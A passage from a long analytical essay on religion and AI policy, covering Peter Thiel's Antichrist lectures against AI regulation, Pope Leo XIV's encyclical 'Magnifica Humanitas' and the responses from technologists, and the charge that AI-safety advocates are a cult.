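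Thiel uses two other verses to connect the prophecy to technology. He reads the Book of Daniel's description of the time of the end, when "many shall run to and fro, and knowledge shall be increased", as a reference to globalisation and science. Francis Bacon, who appears in Noble's history of religion and technology, put the same verse on the title page of a book in 1620. In his first letter to the Thessalonians, Paul warns that sudden destruction will come when people say "peace and safety", and Thiel calls that the Antichrist's slogan.

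The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist. Thiel combines it with the second letter, which doesn't use the word either, although Christians have read these passages together for centuries. Some scholars think "peace and safety" echoes Roman propaganda. If they are right, the empire that promised safety was also the one early Christians identified as the katechon.

### From fear of technology to a world state

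Thiel sees nuclear war, environmental catastrophe and runaway AI as real threats, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*. He thinks frightened people will submit to whoever promises to prevent these disasters. In his view, the dangers cross borders, so only a world government could keep that promise, and nobody could escape from it. Thiel considers such a government the Antichrist's. He told an audience that whether to have one world is in a sense the same question as "Antichrist or Armageddon", according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. In his view, anyone who campaigns to halt science for the sake of safety therefore helps the Antichrist, whether or not they mean to.

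Much of this argument works without faith. An unbeliever can replace "the Antichrist" with "a permanent dictatorship", since a tyranny with modern surveillance and no foreign rivals might last a very long time. Bostrom himself has listed a repressive world regime among the existential risks. To a believer, the outcome is more certain. Anyone who accepts a prophecy that a tyrant will come promising safety will see a promise of safety as a warning sign, however sensible the proposal.

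Without the prophecy, people have to compare the two dangers. Suppose an AI treaty would lower the chance of human extinction by five percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by two. Someone who considers the outcomes equally bad should support it. Thiel appears to give no estimate of either effect.

Thiel's claims about politics can be tested, including his claim that fear of catastrophe leads to world government. Yudkowsky's nuclear precedent counts against that claim, since fear of nuclear war led to treaties, not a world state. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about climate policy, where the Paris accord sets targets but national legislatures and courts carry them out, and voters can remove the governments responsible.

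Most existing and proposed AI rules don't require a world state, contrary to another of Thiel's testable claims. New York can regulate the companies that do business there, and the European Union's AI Act applies within the Union. Yudkowsky's ban is the hard case, because it would have to apply everywhere, by force if necessary. Thiel is right to worry about that much coercion, as Yudkowsky did in 2000. But under a treaty imposing it, the United States and China would each keep their own armies, courts and taxes, so the arrangement would still fall short of a world government.

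### The lectures

Thiel's argument became famous through four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, organised by the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) announced them as off the record. The first took place on 15 September 2025, and SFist (2025) reported it the same day. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel, Jeffrey Epstein, and the Antichrist* listed the others for 22 and 29 September and 6 October. Recordings soon reached the press.

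The UnPopulist instead describes San Francisco as the last stop in a series that Thiel had already given at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin. He had certainly spoken on the subject before. *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Obsession* places his first major lecture in Paris in 2023, and the investor Joe Lonsdale, a friend who helped found the University of Austin, confirms in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that Thiel lectured there privately. But The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) used recordings of the San Francisco series, and his best-known remarks come from those recordings.

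In late January 2026 Thiel spoke at the Académie des sciences morales et politiques in Paris, at the invitation of the philosopher Chantal Delsol. On 15 March he began four days of lectures in Rome, a few streets from the Vatican. The Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association hosted the lectures, according to the Catholic Herald (2026). PBS reports that early accounts placed the event at the Angelicum, the Dominican university where Pope Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis, but the university denied organising it.

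That autumn Thiel took a four-part series to Nashville. He spoke there on 28 September and 5 October, according to Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*, which relays recordings obtained by Politico. Blaze Media's *Peter Thiel has everything. Maybe he just wants to be 19 again* (2026) describes one evening in the city's Masonic Grand Lodge, where Thiel, dressed all in white, mostly read from a text to an audience that included many young men in coats and ties.

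### What he said about the people he named

In his first San Francisco lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to RealClearReligion's *Thiel’s ‘Antichrist’ Obsession* (2025), which follows the Post, the sentence ended "it's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. So he presented them as examples of a type and as the Antichrist's helpers, but did not claim that any of them was the Antichrist. According to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, he called Thunberg "maybe sort of a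 type or a shadow" and said Andreessen could not be the Antichrist because "the Antichrist is popular".

This mostly misdescribes what these three people want. Yudkowsky wants to ban one technology. Bostrom suggested moving fast to AGI in his 2026 paper, though part of the charge fits him, because he argued in 2019 that sufficiently dangerous technologies might call for much stronger global governance. Thunberg mostly demands that existing governments cut emissions faster.

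Reports of what Thiel said about Leo XIV often go beyond his recorded words. *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, in Christopher Hale's newsletter Letters from Leo, claimed that Thiel had cast Leo as a possible Antichrist and had urged Vice President JD Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions. Aleteia repeated much of this with the word "reportedly". Reason, which had the recordings, quotes narrower remarks. Thiel worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would quarrel more, because he feared a union of church and state.

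Thiel has since attacked the pope on other grounds. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, he said that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", arguing that the pope's call to regulate AI might influence Americans but nobody in China. The audience laughed, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). In Berlin that September, he called Leo "a useful idiot for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. In Nashville, he said that Leo had taken up AI to distract people from the sexual abuse of children in the Church. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* replies that Leo named AI as a priority two days after his election in May 2025 and has met abuse survivors several times since.

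Given his remark in Aspen and his lectures, Thiel could accept almost no AI regulation. He objects that rules binding only America would help China win, and that rules also binding China would need the kind of world authority he associates with the Antichrist. Both objections could be correct, but only the second is based on the Bible. Andreessen and Trump also make the first, without citing the Bible.

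In July 2026, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. The essay argues that an earlier pope, Benedict XVI, believed he was living in the end times but mostly kept this to himself. It asks whether Benedict thought his successor, Francis, was the Antichrist, and concludes that Benedict instead suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted all religions to agree on a shared ethic as a path to world peace. The essay does not name Leo, and it mentions AI only in a list of dangers that young people fear. Lichtenberg nevertheless reads it as portraying the Antichrist as a technology regulator, an argument Thiel actually makes in his lectures.

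### America, Palantir and fifty years of stagnation

Thiel openly admits that Schmitt's idea has a problem, because any country strong enough to hold back the Antichrist is also strong enough to become him. He calls the United States "the natural candidate for katechon and Antichrist". America has resisted a world state through its anti-communism, its control of the currency used to trade oil, and its Christianity, but it also runs much of the machinery that a world state would need. In his third San Francisco lecture, Thiel listed tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions among the features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

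If America could play either role, the theory doesn't settle whether a stronger American government makes the world safer. This matters for Thiel in particular because Palantir sells governments tools to combine and search data about people, and has assisted the Trump administration's deportation campaign. In a 2025 interview quoted in The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*, Ross Douthat of the New York Times suggested that an Antichrist might halt all further progress but keep what Palantir had already built. Thiel answered, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing", and turned to his complaint about stagnation. Douthat's question shows that the theory could also support restraint. If the danger is a government that uses technology to control everyone, limits on AI surveillance would help hold it back.

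Thiel has long complained that technology is stagnating. In Rome he gave the example that aeroplanes are slower than they were a few decades ago. He told Douthat that the whole world had submitted for 50 years to "peace and safetyism". If so, 50 years of excessive caution have not produced a world government, which is evidence against his claim that fear leads to tyranny. He also told Douthat that AI was probably about as important as the internet of the late 1990s. On that estimate, a pause in AI would delay substantial benefits but would hardly end science.

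Thiel now warns against the work of Yudkowsky's institute, but he was an early backer of both the institute and DeepMind. At the time, the institute still hoped to build superintelligence itself, so a donor who wanted faster progress could support both.

Thiel is probably sincere about his theology, although self-interest alone would explain his opposition to regulation. Lichtenberg describes Thiel's Antichrist as "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", and points out that Thiel has argued against regulators on political and economic grounds for 30 years. But Thiel has also been interested in Schmitt's katechon for decades, and the lectures are a poor way to lobby because they have brought him protesters, ridicule on the television show *South Park* and a quarrel with the Catholic Church. His faith seems to have greatly raised the stakes of a political position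 he already held, and it has not made him suspicious of his own companies.

### Theologians answer

Palaver, who studies Girard as well as Schmitt, read the same books as Thiel, but Arc reports that he was extremely critical of Schmitt's ideas, while Thiel embraced them. In a 1995 essay on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Palaver connected the katechon with the old sacrificial order, which holds back violence with violence of its own. Girard thought that the gospels had exposed that order, so a follower of Girard has reason to distrust anyone who defends it as Christian.

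Girard's theory also applies to the lectures. It predicts that a frightened community will blame a few people for its troubles, and Thiel told a paying audience that a climate campaigner and an AI theorist were the Antichrist's soldiers. Daniel Rober, a Catholic scholar, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's ideas seem like "scapegoating of the left". Thiel could answer that Girard's scapegoats were innocent, while Yudkowsky does want governments to stop a technology by force. But Thiel needs the prophecy to argue that wanting a treaty amounts to serving the Antichrist. It would be unfair to blame Girard for Thiel's accusations. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* questions critics' attempts to trace Thiel's right-wing politics to Girard.

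Paolo Benanti, the priest who has advised two popes on AI, responded to the Rome lectures with an essay called "American Heresy". According to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026), he compared Thiel's project to "theological regime change". The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro objected in *Peter Thiel in Rome* that Thiel was turning theology into ideology. Both were defending the Church's authority as well as a doctrine. But non-Catholics can share their complaint, because Thiel always finds the Antichrist among people whose policies he already opposed.

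Others dispute his scholarship. Thiel told his Paris audience that he liked the French spelling *Antéchrist* because *ante* means "before" and so captures the order of events. The historian Joël Schnapp, in *Peter Thiel et le fascisme de la fin des temps*, points out that the name means someone who is against Christ, and that Isidore of Seville was already correcting this mistake in the seventh century. Thiel also says he discusses the Antichrist because nobody else does. David Gibson of Fordham University, whose analysis RELEVANT summarises, replies that the end times are a theme throughout American Christianity, and calls Thiel's theology "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview".

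Gibson thinks Thiel misreads Benedict too, since the late pope was writing about the future of the Church, not predicting when the end would come. VoegelinView finds the essay's quotations convincing, and some are striking, such as Benedict's statement in a 2015 letter that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". But Benedict never named Küng as the Antichrist, and none of these quotations addresses whether governments should regulate AI.

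A conservative Christian objection is stronger. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* questions why the Antichrist would want to stop technology. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist gains immense technological power and then blocks further progress that might threaten it. But another breakthrough could just as easily increase that power, and a ruler who wanted to rival Christ's miracles would have every reason to pursue it. Tyrants have usually tried to control science and benefit from it. Stalin, for example, wanted an atomic bomb as soon as he learned that the Americans were building one. If the Antichrist behaved the same way, rapid progress could help him as much as a pause would.

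In a brief reply quoted in Baker's *The Church of Silicon*, Yudkowsky said that authorities from several denominations do not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief. The reply addresses Thiel's theology but not the political worry about how a global ban would be enforced, which Yudkowsky discusses elsewhere. Bostrom and Thunberg do not seem to have replied.

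### Vance and the evidence of influence

The most obvious way for the lectures to influence policy is through Vance. He worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, and in 2022 Thiel gave $15 million to a group supporting his Senate campaign. In his 2026 memoir, *Communion*, Vance says Thiel played an important part in the spiritual journey that led him to the Catholic Church. He called Thiel "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met".

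That shows personal influence, but not that Vance accepts Thiel's view of the Antichrist. Thiel complained that Vance was too close to the pope, which suggests he had not persuaded Vance on religion. Thiel's attacks on Pope Leo may even harm Vance, a Catholic whom some Democrats already criticise for his ties to Thiel.

The Trump administration has tried to free AI from safety regulation, and Mother Jones (2026) writes that in doing so it "appears to be heeding" Thiel and other religious technologists. But the policy has simpler explanations. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, eight months before the San Francisco lectures, and in 2026 he said he opposed a slowdown because of competition. Investors and AI companies were also spending heavily to prevent state regulation. David Sacks, who worked with Thiel at PayPal and later advised Trump on AI, argued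 against regulation without mentioning the Antichrist, as far as Aleteia reports. He was responding to the pope's encyclical on AI, and he first praised its concern for human dignity.

The lectures also contain few proposals that an official could carry out. Reason notes that Thiel refused to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves. His money and friendships have probably affected American policy on AI, but no public evidence connects a particular decision to his theology.

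## Christian technologists and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

Thiel is one of several Christians in Silicon Valley who think their faith gives them a reason to build AI, though the others mostly don't rely on his theory about regulators and the Antichrist. Pope Leo XIV, who leads 1.4 billion Catholics, thinks the same faith means governments should slow AI down. All of them believe in God and a life after death, so we can't use the content test for religion to predict which side a person will take.

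### The Christian case for building

The ACTS 17 Collective, which organised Thiel's San Francisco lectures, takes its name from the chapter of the Bible in which Paul debates with philosophers in Athens. The letters also stand for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society". Michelle Stephens, co-founder of a health start-up, began the group with her husband Trae in 2024, after Thiel spoke about Christianity at Trae's fortieth birthday party. She has said that Christians learn to serve the poor, but rich and powerful people need Jesus just as much. The group therefore tries to bring influential people to Christianity. It gave Thiel's argument an audience but did not adopt it, and it seems to have no published position on AI policy.

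Trae Stephens is a partner at Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, and a co-founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In "Choose Good Quests", a 2022 essay written with Markie Wagner, he argued that people with money and talent should take on hard problems that would improve the future, not easy ones that merely pay. Someone could accept the essay's whole argument, which is about what to build, and still want strict rules for AI. Stephens has taken a more definite position on weapons, defending his work in a 2024 interview with Wired by appealing to the just war tradition, the Christian teaching on when and how states may fight.

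Katherine Boyle, a Catholic, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, where she helps run a fund for defence, manufacturing and other companies the firm thinks serve the national interest. Mother Jones describes her as leading the effort to persuade Christians that technology has a godly purpose, and says that she, Stephens and Thiel treat progress as a moral good that Christians are obliged to pursue. In a 2025 speech at the American Enterprise Institute, she argued that technology could strengthen families against an overreaching state. This argument for smaller government implies little about whether developers of the most powerful models should have to pass safety tests. Her firm's election spending is much clearer evidence on that question than her religious views.

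Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur who describes himself as a Christian, thinks the industry still lacks a proper moral defence. In a short essay that spread widely in January 2026, he blamed high taxes and heavy regulation for Boston's failure as a centre of technology. He thought these policies reflected a growing belief among the city's elites that rapid technological change was unsettling or even dangerous. He warned that the whole industry will go the same way if technologists "cannot articulate why innovation is a moral imperative". He told Mother Jones that the tech right needs an "apologetic", the Christian term for a reasoned defence of the faith to people who do not share it. Public opinion may help explain his worry. More than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according to a Pew survey that the magazine cites.

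Manidis calls for a defence of innovation as a Christian duty more than he makes one. By his own account, the average American associates AI with rising power bills, scams against grandparents and sexual content shown to children. A Christian can hardly have a duty to speed those up, so the defence would have to explain which innovations are imperative. His essay implies support for lower taxes and lighter regulation, but it does not address whether anyone should race to build superintelligence.

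Only Pat Gelsinger connects speed to the end of history. He ran Intel, the chip company, until late 2024 and then became executive chair of Gloo, which makes technology for churches. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that he described his life's mission as working on technology that would improve everybody's life and "hasten the coming of Christ's return". The idea has a basis in evangelical belief. Matthew's gospel says that the end will come after all nations have heard the Christian message, and missionaries have long used printing presses and radio to reach them. On that reading, hastening the end means spreading the message faster, and a good translation program would help more than a superintelligence. Gelsinger has compared AI to Gutenberg's press and wants churches to help shape it, but neither view is a reason to abolish safety rules.

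Gelsinger and Thiel both favour building AI, but Gelsinger hopes to hasten the biblical end of the world, while Thiel wants to hold back the Antichrist, who precedes it.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain who has compared Silicon Valley to a religion, sees the alliance between Christianity and technology as a marriage of convenience. "They're trying to imbue wealth with meaning," he told Mother Jones. That may well be true of some investors, but Stephens and Boyle could have defended their investments in secular terms, as most of their colleagues do.

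Other Christians reject the case for building altogether. Paul Kingsnorth, a British environmental activist who became an Orthodox Christian, argues in *Against the Machine* (2025) that technology behaves almost like a conscious being with plans of its own. He thinks it is teaching young people to see their bodies as a problem, and that they will eventually try to leave their bodies behind. Mother Jones called his prose entertaining but his argument frantic and conspiratorial. The book was a bestseller, and a reviewer in Christianity Today called it "trenchant and terrifying".

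### Leo's account of people and machines

Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), appeared on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of papal teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as another industrial revolution, raising similar questions about wages, property and power.

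Leo's most forceful claim is that AI is not human and only imitates parts of human intelligence and behaviour. *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, quotes the main passage. Leo writes that AI systems have no bodies or experiences and feel no joy or pain. He adds that they do not mature through relationships or know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Aleteia explains the theology behind this claim, which holds that people have a conscience and can love and take responsibility because they are made in the image of God, and that machines can simulate these capacities but never possess them.

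Leo claims both that today's AI has no experiences and that no future machine will have any. Few researchers think that present computers have experiences, so the first claim is fairly safe. The second is much harder to know, and someone who doesn't share his theology may reasonably leave it open. His practical advice doesn't depend on the answer, though, because a company that replaces its staff with software harms them whether or not the software can feel.

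Leo illustrates the choice facing developers with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, people who share one language try to build a tower at Babel that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined city together. Leo asks engineers what they are building, and whether it is a bid for power or a shared responsibility. He does not tell them to stop work, because rebuilding Jerusalem also required builders.

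Leo's comments on ownership make the comparison between Babel and Jerusalem less vague, since any AI company would say that it is rebuilding Jerusalem. He does not want data to belong only to private owners, and he criticises the concentration of digital power in a few corporations. A laboratory that kept the benefits and the decisions to itself would be closer to Babel, even if its intentions were good.

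Leo also criticises transhumanism for offering a "purely technical form of salvation". He considers human limits, including death, part of what makes people great. This view is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's hope and close to Verdon's remark that he is "for death". But doctors have been pushing back human limits for centuries with the Church's approval. Leo's praise of limits does not draw a clear enough line to decide whether a drug that doubled the human lifespan would be medicine or false salvation.

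### What "disarming" AI means

The encyclical's most quoted demand is that AI be "disarmed". Leo means this partly literally, as he condemns the use of AI in warfare and warns against letting it make lethal decisions. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* also quotes him calling the just war theory "now outdated" because people have so often used it to justify any kind of war. Aleteia reports, more mildly, that he finds the traditional theory insufficient for autonomous weapons. Either version puts him in direct conflict with Stephens, who uses the same theory to defend making such weapons.

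"Disarming" AI also has a wider meaning. According to Big Technology's *The Pope Takes On AI*, Leo likens AI to a weapon of war and wants AI companies to compete less intensely. Letters from Leo's *The Grand Humbling* adds that one section of the encyclical addresses accelerationist rhetoric and the idea that safety rules hold back national greatness. Disarming AI therefore seems to mean that companies and states should stop treating it as a way to defeat each other. It cannot mean getting rid of AI, since Leo calls it a "valuable tool".

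### Slower, but no moratorium

Leo wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", and asks for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight. Big Technology reads him as suggesting that a pause can be compatible with progress. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace, Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had long been talking about the idea.

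Leo has been more cautious when asked about catastrophe. On 28 September, on his flight home from France, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do to keep AI from endangering humanity. La Nación's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* carries the Associated Press account of his answer. Leo said leaders needed to "sit down and talk" and people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He openly disagreed with Trump, who had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", but Leo also said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

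None of these statements calls on laboratories to stop training models, sets a limit on how capable AI may become or specifies how long a slowdown should last. They fall short of both the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 and its later call to prohibit superintelligence, which Paolo Benanti signed. Leo clearly favors restraint, but he has not advocated a moratorium.

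Catholics who work on AI disagree about whether Pope Leo should go further. Matthew Sanders runs Longbeard, which makes AI products for the Church, including Magisterium AI. In August 2025 he told Religion News Service that a papal appeal to halt AI would be a waste of time, because the United States and China were competing for its military and economic uses. He objected on geopolitical rather than doctrinal grounds. Just over a year later, Gina Christian reported in *Experts* (2026) that two Catholic specialists thought the industry's own calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

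### An atheist in the Synod Hall

Leo presented the encyclical in person, which popes rarely do, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the speakers who joined him. Olah leads the company's research on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) describes him as a self-declared atheist.

Olah told the audience that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Olah (2026) concludes that people outside those incentives have to watch the companies closely and be willing to say hard things. PBS News quotes him asking for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He also warned of a real possibility that AI would replace human labour on a very large scale, the danger that most concerns Leo.

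Olah and Leo differ on what people can still decide about AI. Olah said faith leaders who had talked with Anthropic shared a conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Anthropic's founders likewise assumed in 2021 that AI was coming and that only the outcome was in doubt. Leo wants governments to influence how fast it comes.

Olah and Leo also seemed to disagree about what AI is, though they may both be right. Olah said that researchers find internal states in the models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". Leo had just published a text denying that AI feels joy or pain. A state functionally mirrors fear if it plays the part in a model's behaviour that fear plays in a person's, for instance by making the model avoid something. Finding such a state does not show whether the model feels anything.

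Some critics thought Olah should not have been there. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* called his appearance "a fundamentally hollow gesture", noting that Anthropic had recently removed its promise to pause training. The objection is fair, because outside critics have little influence over a company that drops a promise once it becomes hard to keep. In its introduction to Olah (2026), *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas*", Anthropic says it took part to widen the conversation about AI. Paolo Ruffini, a Vatican official, defended the Church's part in the arrangement by saying that dialogue was better than silence.

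### How technologists answered

Marc Andreessen mocked the pope six months before the encyclical. On 7 November 2025, Leo posted on X that technological innovation could be a way of taking part in God's creation, and asked everyone who builds AI to develop systems that reflect justice and reverence for life. Andreessen replied that weekend with a derisive meme, and deleted it within hours as criticism mounted. Leo had given builders a more exalted role than most of their critics do, and had asked them only to use moral judgement, without proposing any regulation. Andreessen had already listed tech ethics among the enemies in his manifesto.

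The industry's response to the encyclical was fairly muted. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, agreed with Leo that AI should serve people, and asked how anyone could stop governments from using "sweeping power over AI development" to censor, surveil and control citizens. He called this "the real alignment problem", according to Mint. His worry, which resembles Thiel's, would be a strong objection to a state that licensed every model and read every conversation, but it is a weaker one to legal frameworks and independent oversight, because laws can also forbid governments to use AI for surveillance. Leo counts such surveillance among AI's dangers. Letters from Leo, a newsletter that strongly favours the pope, points out that Sacks invests in the companies that such rules would cover.

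Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, shared the full text of the encyclical and replied "yes" to one extract. In it, Leo describes data and algorithms as new forms of property that should benefit everyone. Dorsey's approval of that passage doesn't necessarily mean he supports slowing AI development.

Blake Scholl, whose company Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take". Technological revolutions destroy some jobs and create others, he wrote, and people who cling to jobs would still be ploughing fields by hand. History supports his argument as long as people remain better than machines at something employers will pay for. Displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices because farm machines couldn't do the jobs there. An AGI could, so it might take many of the new jobs too. Leo anticipated this case, warning that a technically advanced society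 could still condemn most people to "forced inactivity" by guaranteeing work only to a few.

Dean Ball's criticism of the encyclical is more fundamental. Ball had led the drafting of the Trump administration's plan for AI and would later sign "Pacing the Frontier" as an OpenAI employee. He thinks humanity is building machines that will surpass it in the kinds of thought it values most, which will be "a kind of grand humbling". He thinks Leo avoids this problem by insisting that AI cannot "really" do one thing or another. Ball wanted the Church to explain where human meaning comes from once machines can think, but thought it had instead taken on the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate".

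Leo does have an answer, though it may not be in the form Ball wanted. If people's worth comes from being made in the image of God, it doesn't depend on their being the most intelligent things on Earth. Newborn babies and people with dementia have it too. A machine that surpassed every scientist would humble people without reducing their dignity. But Ball is right that listing what machines lack is a poor way to make this point, because it could lead readers to think that human dignity would be in danger if machines gained any of those things. Yuval Levin, a conservative Jewish writer, made a similar complaint in The New Atlantis. He admired the encyclical but thought that Leo defined AI mostly by what it is not and never seriously addressed its command of language.

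The Catholic editor Matthew Walther argued in the New York Times that AI is "unambiguously evil," that nobody should have started building it, and that Leo was naive to try to manage it. His position is unusually strict even among Catholics, and it would rule out the medical and educational uses that Leo welcomes.

Jeremy Nixon, who used to work in Google's AI lab and co-founded AGI House, a shared home for AI researchers in San Francisco, doubted that the encyclical would have any effect on Silicon Valley. He told the New York Times that it read like the policy papers think tanks exchange, and that the Church could not have a position on AI because it did not understand it. But nobody needs to understand a neural network to judge what unemployment does to a family, and Leo acknowledges that even the people who build these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work.

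Nixon's language is far more religious than Andreessen's. He said that AI would do what many religions claim their gods can do, and compared its arrival to the Second Coming. After the encyclical appeared, he and his friends wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem". Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, told the same newspaper that people in the field speak "matter-of-factly" of building a machine God. Nixon's start-up is trying to automate the creation of AI, which fits his hopes, but many people without such hopes are working on the same problem.

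Yoshua Bengio, who has long argued for international cooperation on AI safety, agreed with Leo's main message and wrote that the Vatican "can and must play a role" in raising public awareness. Tanishq Abraham, the founder of a medical AI research centre, praised Leo for his nuanced view that technology is not inherently evil but is never neutral.

### Dignity and extinction as grounds for restraint

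Leo and Yudkowsky both want AI to slow down, but they would disagree about an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly and did every job more cheaply than a person could. Yudkowsky's argument for a ban would no longer apply to it, because his fear is of a machine that nobody can control. Leo would have more reason to object than before. He calls work "a requirement of the human condition", a way of maturing as well as of earning money, so paying everybody a generous income would not satisfy him. (One may doubt whether all work deserves this praise, since many people are happy to retire.)

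Leo and Yudkowsky also disagree about what partial measures can achieve. Yudkowsky thinks that closing 5% of AI research would save nobody. But a law that covered only 5% of workers would still protect them, and one army that refused to let AI choose its targets would spare some lives even if other armies went ahead. Leo can therefore welcome national laws and company rules that Yudkowsky regards as nearly useless, and he doesn't need a treaty that every country obeys or the world authority that Thiel fears.

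Leo's case is also easier to check, because people can already count lost jobs and see what AI does in wars, whereas Yudkowsky's fear depends on machines that don't yet exist. Leo's concerns support rules about work, weapons and ownership, and a pace slow enough for law to keep up, but they would hardly justify bombing a data centre. If Yudkowsky is right about extinction, Leo's measures would not prevent it.

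### Effects on the companies

Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon visited Leo before he published the encyclical, and Anthropic was already holding briefings for faith leaders at its San Francisco offices. Aleteia describes such visits as a kind of lobbying. The visits show that the companies wanted the pope's goodwill, but not that they let him influence what they build.

No company appears to have changed its conduct because of the encyclical. Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training later in 2026, but their leaders were worried about break-ins by AI agents and the growing speed of AI research. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators resembles Olah's request in Rome for people who will tell the laboratories when they are failing. But the evaluator it admitted, METR, is made up of technical specialists, and Anthropic already had reasons to want such checks under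 its 2023 position.

The encyclical has had a more visible effect on campaigners. PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* used it to recruit people to demand a pause, which goes further than Leo's own demands. Governments could do more than campaigners to change the companies' conduct, but praise for Leo has not yet led to the rules he wants. Vance called the encyclical "very profound". Brian Burch, the American ambassador to the Holy See, attended its presentation, agreed that AI should serve humanity, and restated his government's policy of leaving development to the private sector.

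## Calling the advocates of restraint a cult

Opponents of restraint mostly accuse secular people of being religious, even though Pope Leo, the head of an actual church, also asks for restraint. They usually target effective altruism (EA), the movement whose donors helped fund Anthropic at the start, and usually call it a "cult". Calling a warning cultish lets someone dismiss it without discussing how dangerous AI is. Senior members of the Trump administration did this in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had asked for a slower pace.

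### From 2023 to the attack on Altman's home

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen compared people who fear extinction by AI to an apocalypse cult. That December, Politico's *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult obsessed with AI* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the movement's billionaires were spending heavily in Washington and influencing how the White House and Congress approached regulation. Some observers quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* thought a rational approach to human suffering had turned into an obsession with doomsday. Most later versions of the charge contain the same two complaints, that the beliefs are strange and that rich people pay to spread them.

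David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of EA billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025). ("Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.) But people may distrust AI simply because they fear for their jobs and privacy.

Before dawn one day in April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to "kill everyone inside". By May prosecutors had charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder, but the case had not come to trial. According to Religion News Service, he had no criminal record, and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. He was also deeply afraid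 of AI. On an anti-AI chat server, he had mused about violence against technology leaders, and in a podcast interview in January he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence.

Andreessen wrote on X the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. He added a photograph of Charles Manson, whose followers committed murders for him in 1969. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky published his essay against private violence within days and put some of the blame on accelerationists.

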